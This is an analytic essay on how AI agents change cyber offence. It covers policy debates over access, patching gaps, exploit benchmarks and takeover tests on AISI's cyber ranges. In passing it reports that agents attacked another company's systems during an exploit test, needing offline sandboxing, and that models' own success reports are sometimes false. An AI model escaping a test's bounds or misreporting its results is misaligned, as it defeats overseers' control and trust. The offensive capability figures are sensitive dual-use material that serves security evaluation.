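Lukošiūtė and Swanda said in advance that they would be more worried by, for example, an open-weight model without safety training that answered their questions much more accurately, or freely available software that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. Such software would save labour and let attackers work on a larger scale.

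In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. It attributed the rise largely to widely available attack software combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Martin, the NCSC found that AI agents work faster than unaided people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. These findings meet three of the framework's four conditions for adoption: lower cost, larger scale and easy access. Applying the framework's criteria today should therefore produce a higher rating than the moderate one it produced in 2025.

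The size of the "marked rise" is hard to judge because no figure is given. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave typical attackers nothing they could not already get. This suggests more attacks of a familiar kind, as CSIS predicted. The agents do not meet the fourth condition, avoiding detection, because they are noisy and easy to spot. The NCSC warns that this may change if the software's developers start to prioritise stealth.

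## The view that defenders and access decide the outcome

Some people accept that agents are highly capable but think the harm depends on who has the models, when they get them, and how quickly defenders repair the flaws the models find. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) wrote in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that "what matters is who adopts the capabilities in what way and how fast." *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

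### An old ability at a lower price

In a 2026 opinion article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank where he is a fellow, James Lewis argued that Mythos changes the cost of hacking more than it changes what the best hackers can do. Software already contains thousands of vulnerabilities, and the leading cyber powers, such as the US, China, Russia, the UK and Israel, have probably been able to find and exploit them for years using human hackers. America's main opponents employ thousands of hackers, perhaps tens of thousands, and a model like Mythos replaces some of them with machines. These states can now do more hacking, but Lewis thinks they already succeeded so often that the extra losses will be small.

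Advanced criminal groups, mainly Russian-speaking ransomware gangs, also have the skills they need, so AI mostly helps them attack more cheaply and on a larger scale. Lewis expects the biggest benefits to go to states without dedicated hacking units and criminals without much money or expertise. The result would be a costly but not existential surge in crime. Lewis worries most about banks, which have protected themselves better than most organisations and so have more to lose if attackers find new flaws.

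The claim about intelligence services is plausible but hard to check, because they keep their abilities secret and Lewis gives no figures for their success rate. It is also hard to reconcile with the size of their staffs, since a state that pays tens of thousands of hackers evidently finds their labour useful and should find cheaper labour useful too. Lewis has to assume that such states can already reach nearly everything they want. IAPS disagrees. Its paper on Mythos argues that a state with enough computing power could search a chosen target's software for flaws on demand instead of relying on a stockpile, which would be a new ability.

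Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, also expected little benefit for states, partly because states already had the resources they needed and partly because models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The second reason has weakened a good deal since.

Lewis argues more convincingly that major powers hold back in peacetime because they fear escalation, not because they lack skill. AI doesn't remove that fear, but it may make the harm harder to see, since Lewis expects states to use newly found flaws to plant hidden code for later.

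### The same model in different hands

The *marginal risk* of a model is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to hacking by counting only the threats that AI creates or amplifies beyond traditional methods. Marginal risk varies by attacker because attackers start with different abilities.

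Suppose a state agency wants to enter 100 networks and can already enter 90 of them. Even a perfect model adds only 10. A small gang can enter 5 of the same networks without the model and 50 with it. The gang gains more from the model, although the state is the more dangerous attacker with or without it.

These numbers are invented, and counting break-ins rather than harm favours Lewis's conclusion. If the last ten networks control power stations, the state's ten break-ins may do more harm than the gang's 45.

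The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an early official comparison from January 2024, covered the next two years. On its scale, "uplift" without a qualifier falls between "moderate uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Part of an attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novices and opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
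| Deceiving people, getting passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Novices gain most in the first two rows, but they start with so little skill that even a large gain can leave them poor hackers. The NCSC also expected AI to give them no help in moving through a network after breaking in, and attackers who can't do that often gain little from the break-in. The NCSC made that forecast before agents could complete an attack across a whole test network.

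RAND, a research institute, has since tested lower-skilled people directly. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to leading 2025 models and compared them with a control group without access. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Refusals also hindered the participants with AI, half of whom had at least one request turned down.

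In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the same team (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then gave the challenges to an agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, using models available in April 2026 and simple instructions that needed no real security knowledge. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers ran the agent themselves rather than testing it with novices, a person had to step in when a process hung, and the targets had no active defenders. Still, people with the least skill gain the most from an agent, because it can do nearly all of the work, while a chatbot mostly helps people who can do the rest themselves.

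CSIS's point that beginners often cannot recognise a model's mistakes applies more to the chatbot trial than to the agent test, though a beginner could also miss an agent's mistakes on a live network. One case also suggests that groups with little skill can benefit from AI. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime reports that FunkSec, a gang with apparently limited technical skill, briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware group in 2024, and that AI had written much of its code.

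Marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. Lewis compares Mythos with human hackers. Saxe compares new closed models with open-weight ones that attackers can already download and strip of their safety training, and against that baseline one more closed model adds little risk. *5 Takes on Mythos* objects, much as Wiblin does, that a small lead over earlier models is not reassuring when progress is fast. Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. A company deciding whether to release a model should compare it with what attackers already have, but a hospital setting its security budget should consider the total change since its last budget.

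### Release widely, or let defenders go first

Both sides of the argument over access draw on the hope that defenders can eventually find nearly every flaw. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, summarise Garfinkel and Dafoe's (2019) result that extra investment tends to help attackers when attackers and defenders both invest little, and defenders when both invest heavily. A defender who has invested little has probably missed whatever flaw the attacker finds, but any fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a thorough defender may find them all.

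A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds in time, the average number left for the attacker to use is

100 × p × (1 − p)

This is 9 when p is 10%, 25 when p is 50%, and 9 again when p is 90%. Giving both sides better models first makes things worse, then better. (Real programs keep changing, and new code brings new flaws, so defenders never quite finish.)

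Advocates of wide release think defenders would do well against attackers. Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe also thinks skilled attackers have less to gain, because they can already get into any organisation they choose. Saxe would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and rapid responses to abuse, and expects the monitoring to deter serious attackers from using them.

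R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that a bank would have the advantage over an attacker with the same model, because the bank can continuously scan its own source code and permanently remove flaws that the attacker could only exploit. It therefore objects to access programmes that favour large, well-known firms and leave smaller defenders waiting.

The example works best for software the bank wrote itself, because for much of the rest it has to wait for a supplier to issue a fix. Even if defenders have more computing power overall, individual defenders may not have enough. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part.

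Saxe also wants American labs to release stronger open-weight models, which nobody could monitor. Saxe accepts that such models would help some attackers, but thinks it would be worse for democracies to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. Both risks are hard to measure, and the case for monitored access doesn't depend on how Saxe weighs them.

The case for giving defenders a head start is that they may not otherwise repair flaws in time. If they repair only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the number of usable flaws becomes 100 × p × (1 − p/2). That is 9.5 when p is 10%, 37.5 when it is 50%, and 49.5 when it is 90%. In this model, better AI for both sides keeps helping attackers as long as defenders repair half or less of what they find. If defenders get the AI first and use the time to repair everything they find, attackers have 9 usable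 flaws instead of 49.5 when p is 90%.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, call this strategy *differential access*. After a flaw is found, developers must write and test a fix, and each customer must test it again before installing it. Rushing these steps can cause harm, as when a faulty update from CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024. A head start lets developers do some of this work before attackers have the same model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) adds that defenders often adopt new tools later than attackers do, so defenders would still be behind if both sides got access on the same day. Guo and colleagues, who expect attackers to gain more in the short term, also recommend early access for defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some preliminary evidence that early access helped the firms that received it.

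Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricting a model delays its other benefits, makes the developer's claims harder to check, and divides defenders into those with access and those without.

The choice between the two policies depends largely on whether attackers lack the ability during the head start. If they already have it, restricting access mainly hurts the defenders who are left out. R Street thinks attackers already have it, but relies on AISLE's tests, in which the small models had been told which code to examine. A delay of a few months seems more realistic than no delay or a lasting monopoly.

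Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. After a burst of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but was "nervous about it" and conceded that "fine" might understate the turbulence and expense to come.

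### Flaws that stay open

Both policies give defenders better tools for finding flaws, but many defenders lack the time and staff to fix them. In May 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. A published fix can also help attackers at first, because it reveals the flaw in every system that hasn't installed it.

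*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports some evidence from contests between AI agents that attackers have no built-in advantage. But both sides in these contests work on the same systems under the same conditions, and defenders avoid the slow testing and installation that delay repairs in a large organisation.

Some systems never get the fix for a known flaw. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations that invest little in security and struggle to change. Their main example is the credit agency Equifax, which learned of a serious flaw in March 2017 and began installing the fix at once, but missed an application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in that May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice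 them. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its updates and keep an accurate list of its systems. A better tool for finding flaws would not have helped much, since Equifax already knew about this one.

Other systems have no fix to install because the supplier no longer supports them. "We can’t patch everything. We all have systems we can’t patch," said Paul Chichester of the NCSC, quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. He advises designing networks so that a flaw in one old machine does less damage.

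Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of discovered vulnerabilities. But if they ignored the rest because exploiting them took too much skilled work, that figure will be a poor guide to how many they exploit with AI's help.

Carlini and colleagues explain the economics with a simple equation:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

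If preparation costs $100,000 and each victim yields $100, the attacker needs 1,000 victims to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attacker needs only ten. Software with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly targeted popular products. Cheap AI labour makes obscure products worth attacking too.

Murphy and Stone argue that many trailing-edge organisations have relied on being unprofitable targets. Spending little on security may have been reasonable for them, but it becomes a mistake when attacks get cheaper, even if AI helps well-run companies more than it helps criminals. This is the most serious difficulty for both access policies, because a small firm with no security staff gains little from permission to use a model.

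Ee and Kraprayoon argue that governments should do much more than manage access. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that a hospital or water company can use, and send engineers to install them. This addresses the right problem, but it is slow, and training the necessary staff could take years.

Lewis doubts that patching will be enough, and would rather deter attackers through policing, disruption of their networks and punishment short of force. Deterrence requires knowing who the attackers are. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make this harder, at least in the short term, because investigators rely on clues such as reused malware and the hours when an attacker is active, and an agent can write new code and work around the clock. Deterrence may therefore work worst against the many new, unknown attackers whom Lewis expects to gain most.

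## What tests of finding and exploiting flaws measure

An organisation that installs security fixes promptly is fairly safe from an agent that can only exploit published flaws, but not from an agent that can find new flaws. A single score for hacking skill doesn't show whether an agent can find new flaws or only exploit published ones. Most of the best-known tests start from a flaw that somebody has already found and described, so they measure how well an agent exploits flaws, or only whether it can trigger them.

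Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, and Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, introduced harder tests than the older Cybench and CyberGym. Irregular then built FrontierCyber from real products. The five differ in what the agent gets and what it has to do:

| Test | Targets | What the agent gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles from four hacking contests | The puzzle's files and a short description | Retrieving the flag |
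| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects | A description of the flaw and the code before the repair | An input that triggers the flaw |
| ExploitBench | 41 past flaws in one browser engine | A description, the code and the repair | Up to 16 capabilities, the highest being to run the attacker's own code |
| ExploitGym | 898 past flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the core of Linux | A description, the code and an input that triggers the flaw | Running unauthorised code by means of that flaw |
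| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real products | A goal and a starting position | Reaching the goal by any route |

### From a crash to a working exploit

Cybench is the least like real software. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity results in Anthropic's documentation, reports that Mythos's perfect score covered only 35 of its 40 puzzles because of limits in the company's testing infrastructure.

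In CyberGym, the agent must write an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives scores of 83.1% for Mythos and 66.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI later used a revised figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gap between the models almost in half. *CyberGym* (2025) also has a version in which the agent must look for flaws without a description, and another that gives it the repair as well.

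A crash shows that a flaw is real, but an attacker usually wants control of the program. Lee and Brumley object that many tests count a crash as success and so don't measure the hardest part of the work. ExploitBench instead records how far an agent gets with a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome and several other browsers. At the first of five levels, the agent gets V8 to run the faulty code. It then triggers the flaw, gains some control over a walled-off part of V8's memory, gains control outside that part, and finally runs its own code. The 16 capabilities are milestones at these levels. A program checks each one, for instance by putting a random number in memory and testing whether the agent's exploit can read it, so an agent can't pass by falsely claiming success.

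V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a known flaw of this kind. In May 2026, all eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes. Only one of the eight, GPT-5.5, went on to run its own code, with one of the 41 flaws, and it needed OpenAI's own scaffold. Mythos, which was not among the eight, ran its own code with 18 of the flaws. A test that counted only crashes would have shown much less difference between these models.

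ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to build it into an exploit that retrieves a flag. Another AI model then reads the transcript and decides whether the agent used the intended flaw. The agent gets no credit for partial progress. With two hours per task, Mythos succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

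### How the rules change the score

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both include V8, so they allow a rough comparison. With V8's defences on, Mythos succeeded with 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym.

Several differences between the tests could explain this. Lee and Brumley used 41 flaws that, according to Epoch AI, experts already knew or strongly suspected would let an attacker run code. They gave the agent the official repair, which reveals where the flaw is, and allowed three attempts. Wang and colleagues withheld the repair, allowed one attempt, and included many flaws that automated tools had found and that may be of little use to an attacker. Both results can be accurate, but neither measures how often Mythos can exploit V8 flaws in general.

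Some of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible. Its makers told Epoch AI that they think only 60–70% of the flaws allow an agent to run unauthorised code, even with the defences off. Mythos's 157 successes are 17% of all the flaws but about 27% of those that are probably exploitable. CyberGym has a similar but smaller problem, because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. Treating 100% as the maximum score on either test therefore underrates the models.

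ExploitGym's headline scores come from runs with standard protections switched off, such as randomising a program's memory layout to make it harder for an attacker to locate anything. When Wang and colleagues switched the protections on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Four of the other five models solved none of their tasks again. The protections therefore stopped most of these exploits, though two models could still get past them fairly often.

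An agent also gets no credit in ExploitGym for using a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos retrieved the flag 226 times but used a different flaw in 69 of those cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its 210 retrievals. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Less often, it dismissed the intended flaw as useless and searched the program for another.

The rule makes sense for comparing models on the same problem and for helping a defender judge how serious a particular flaw is. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, and if every flag counts, GPT-5.5 was almost level with Mythos. The runs that used a different flaw also show that an agent can find flaws nobody told it about, which ExploitGym does not score.

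Mythos's runs may have been judged slightly too generously. Anthropic ran them and used only a Claude model as the judge, whereas most other runs had a second judge from OpenAI. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human reviewers, the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw, while the OpenAI judge made no mistakes. Mythos also had an extra file of instructions that the other models didn't get. Neither difference could explain Mythos's lead of 157 to 15 over Opus 4.6, but both matter more for its lead over GPT-5.5.

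Limits on effort also affect the models differently. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress on ExploitGym after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Lee and Brumley avoid time limits because they penalise models that run on slow servers, and spending limits because prices vary so much between companies. Instead, they allow 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. This is fairer in some ways, but it penalises models that work in many small steps.

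### Epoch AI's index

Combining many tests reduces the influence of any one test's rules. Epoch AI put about fifteen tests on a common scale and estimated in June 2026 that Mythos was 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This means that at the pace of progress since early 2025, a model as strong as Mythos would have appeared about 7 months later than it did. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is somewhat uncertain.

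The index helps explain why people disagreed about Mythos in the spring. Some testers had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. Much of Mythos's lead in the index comes from newer or harder tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's cyber ranges.

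Epoch AI's index treats 65% as the maximum score on ExploitGym and 95% on CyberGym, to allow for impossible tasks. The ExploitGym figure is a guess, but any maximum of 50% or more gives similar results. A more serious weakness is that the tests count success differently. Most use the average result of a single attempt, but a few use the best of 8, 12 or 16 attempts, which makes an unreliable agent look better. One of the tests also measures defence, not attack. The index is good evidence that Mythos was an unusually large advance, but not that it was a dependable attacker.

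The index also mainly measures exploiting flaws, which Epoch AI treats as a separate ability from finding them. In June, the best models had almost mastered every test of finding flaws in source code that the group knew of. Its best guess is that models before Mythos were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

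Getting better at exploiting flaws can make a model much more useful for finding them, even if it notices no more flaws than before. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms.

### Saturation and contamination

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. It is *contaminated* when a model's training data contains the answers, or enough related material for the model to rely on memory.

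Hacking tests now saturate quickly. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-run security testing, told Axios that the company had concluded by the end of 2025 that public hacking tests were "totally saturated" (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Slater has an interest in making existing tests look inadequate, but AI companies have acted on the same view. In July 2026 Anthropic reported five hacking tests for its model Claude Opus 5, and neither Cybench nor CyberGym was among them. OpenAI has retired its own set of hacking puzzles and a public test of flaws in web applications.

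Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026. In September, less than four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, reported a score of 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. Astra's score, like its other results in this comparison, comes from a run without the safeguards on the public version, which refuses to write exploits.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI gave full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ended with the model running its own code. Astra's perfect score therefore means that it succeeded at least once on every task, but it may still have failed often.

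OpenAI also warns that contamination may have inflated the score. In its example, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. The agents in ExploitGym did something similar, except that they discovered the second flaw.

Mythos had done unusually well with the flaw that Astra failed to exploit in that attempt. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the publicly known exploits for it worked only some of the time, while Mythos's worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the plan Mythos used with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. So success with an old flaw doesn't always come from memory. The example also shows that a model with a perfect score can fail where a model with a much lower score succeeded.

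To get a cleaner result, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the missing 61 points were all due to memory, because the new version differs in other ways:

- Some of the new flaws may not let anyone run code, while Lee and Brumley had good reason to think that theirs would.
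- The new tasks involve official releases of Chrome as well as V8.
- The scoring also seems to differ. Since 39% of 20 isn't a whole number, the new score must either average several attempts or give partial credit, whereas on the old test one success in five attempts earned full marks.

Contamination probably explains part of the fall, but these figures can't show how much.

The comparison between the two models is more informative, although the turn limit distorts it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% instead of 5.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra scored more than three times the higher figure on the new flaws, but only about a quarter more than Sol on the old ones, where saturation had hidden most of the difference between the models.

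Other results suggest that Astra's improvement goes well beyond memorisation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found and used two zero-days while working on the new version of ExploitBench. In a separate internal test, OpenAI gave models the source code of software similar to the programs that confine its own AI agents. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. However, OpenAI chose the targets and ran the test itself.

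Anthropic took a similar precaution with a test on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues removed the problem of contamination by using 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Mythos had to find and exploit each flaw, and it succeeded on all 12 within eight tries, taking a simulated $35 million. With only 12 tasks and a perfect score, the test is already saturated.

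ExploitGym seems to have more room left. Astra scored 42.4% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, with no time limit. If about 65% is the real maximum, however, Astra has already solved roughly two thirds of what anyone could solve. (This is approximate, because the figures come from a revised version with 869 tasks, and the share of impossible ones may have changed.)

The revised version also keeps agents offline, which makes it harder for them to cheat or escape from the test. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents attacked another company's systems while running ExploitGym, so testers now have to secure a test against the agent as well as make it difficult.

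### Real products with no known answer

Scores on tests of finding flaws are also approaching the maximum. In SEC-Bench Pro, which contains 183 known flaws in two browser engines, the agent has to discover a flaw and prove that it is real. OpenAI reports 85.4% for Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had to change the grading first, because the public version did not always show whether an agent had found the right flaw.

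FrontierCyber is much further from saturation, and it reduces contamination by using current products with no planted flaw. For each challenge, Irregular sets the system, the goal and the agent's starting position. For example, an agent might start inside an ordinary phone app and have to obtain a file that the app has no permission to read. The agent can use any route, and it proves success by producing a hidden flag.

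Irregular also looks for partial progress. On some phones, it installs an app with a unique name. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone. If the name appears in the reasoning of a model that controls only the browser, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches its goal.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular ran both models on the same snapshot, a fixed set of products and versions, so changes in the software can't explain the difference. Its results by predicted difficulty are less tidy:

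| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Even more strangely, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was almost the same on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and slightly higher on the Hard ones.

Chance could account for some of this. If the three lower levels had about 73 challenges each, a gap of nine points between two of them would not be surprising. The predictions may also be poor. Irregular bases them on features such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, the strength of the defences and the number of steps an attack is likely to need. These are reasonable guides to what a person would find hard, but an agent that can read a large amount of code without tiring may find other things hard.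 Irregular says that individual predictions can be wrong and that only results across the whole set are reliable.

Astra's 39% therefore doesn't prove that it can do 39% of what a top human hacker finds hard. The rise from 34 to 86 solved challenges is much better evidence of capability, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

Failing all seven Elite challenges is weak evidence of a limit because the sample is so small. A model with a one in four chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about 13% of the time.

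The 86 successes include challenges that use old versions of software with known flaws as well as searches for new ones, so the total is not a count of new flaws. Irregular confirms that Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Besides the database and browser flaws, one allowed an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages that it only had permission to read. This breaks the phone's rules but is much less serious than control of the whole device.

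Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI did. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the released product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

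These results contributed to the company's "Critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability. They show that a determined search can succeed against at least some well-protected software, but two successes on targets that OpenAI selected are too few to estimate how often such a search would work. The results don't necessarily contradict Irregular's, because the targets and resources differed and Irregular's agents had no internet access.

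## Whether agents can take over a whole network

Most exploit tests end once the agent controls a single program or machine. Taking over a network requires many more steps. An agent can be good at each step and still fail overall, because it has to keep track of what it has learned over many hours and recover when a plan goes wrong.

AISI has published the longest series of tests of this ability, all on networks without a security team.

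### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

According to AISI, its ranges start when an attacker has just gained access to the network, so they measure what an intruder can do from there. They don't test the break-in itself, but many real attackers get in with a stolen password.

The Last Ones is AISI's weakly defended 32-step range, which ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would take about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

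The average of 22 steps is a little misleading. If three attempts reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18, which is only slightly further than Mythos's predecessor, Opus 4.6. Mythos stood out because it sometimes completed every step. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still making progress when it reached the cap, so some of the seven might have succeeded with a larger budget.

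An attack that doesn't take over a company's whole network can still do damage, because the intruder may already have found customer records or a mailbox worth stealing. Counts of complete takeovers omit this damage.

Anthropic later produced a new version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could account for part of the gap.

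The newer version of Mythos was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs physical equipment in places such as power stations and factories. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

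Failures on ranges are also hard to interpret because the tests can't show whether a model lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a plan going through a long attack, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains. The difference would matter to an attacker, because a person or a better scaffold can supply some of the planning.

By mid-2026, The Last Ones had become too easy for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, came close to completing all 32 steps. AISI had predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to use for comparing the best models, and it was already planning harder ones.

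### Zero Energy

Agents in The Last Ones were looking for a route that was certain to exist, but Zero Energy has no planted route, so the models had to discover whether there was one. Security experts had also reviewed Zero Energy's design, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest description of the range, which represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the architecture. The network has separate zones for office work, network management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. Each agent started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for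 it. AISI told each agent only that its goal was to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research zone.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it in any run.

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed Mythos for each attempt at the easier range.

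Some news coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI has no precise measure of how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results provide a rough one, since the model nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy.

How the two Astra models got in surprised AISI as much as their scores did. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and says it had not seen such behaviour in its ranges before. These runs are evidence that agents can do more than repeat known techniques, so fixing every known weakness may not be enough to stop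 them.

### Why scores jump from nothing to everything

A moderate improvement at each obstacle in an attack can turn near-certain failure into frequent success, which may partly explain why one model fails every run and another, released a few months later, succeeds in all of them. Suppose an agent must get past 20 obstacles in a row. With an 80% chance at each, it finishes about 1% of the time, and with a 99% chance at each, it finishes about 82% of the time.

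(These numbers are invented, and they assume that every obstacle is equally hard and that the chances are independent. On an undefended range an agent can also try the same obstacle repeatedly, which pushes its chance of eventually passing it towards 100%. Defenders might not let it.)

For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure doesn't mean it was far from succeeding. AISI notes that the model might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

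A test by Booz Allen, an American defence and consulting firm, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. *The Offensive Frontier* describes the test, which uses a running network set up like a company's. Booz Allen scores each model on how many of seven stages it completes, from exploring the network to controlling it, both with and without a valid login at the start. It bases the score on records of what happened on the network and its machines, which matters because models' own reports of success are sometimes false.

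*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos, of the 18 models tested, finished the test, but that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap. Ranking models without scaffolds can therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a lower-ranked one. Booz Allen sells security services and benefits from concern about AI attacks, but this finding undermines its own ranking, which makes it poor advertising for the company.

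### Which way the limits of Zero Energy cut

AISI lists many ways in which Zero Energy differs from a real attack on a company. Some made the models' task easier, while others made it harder.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
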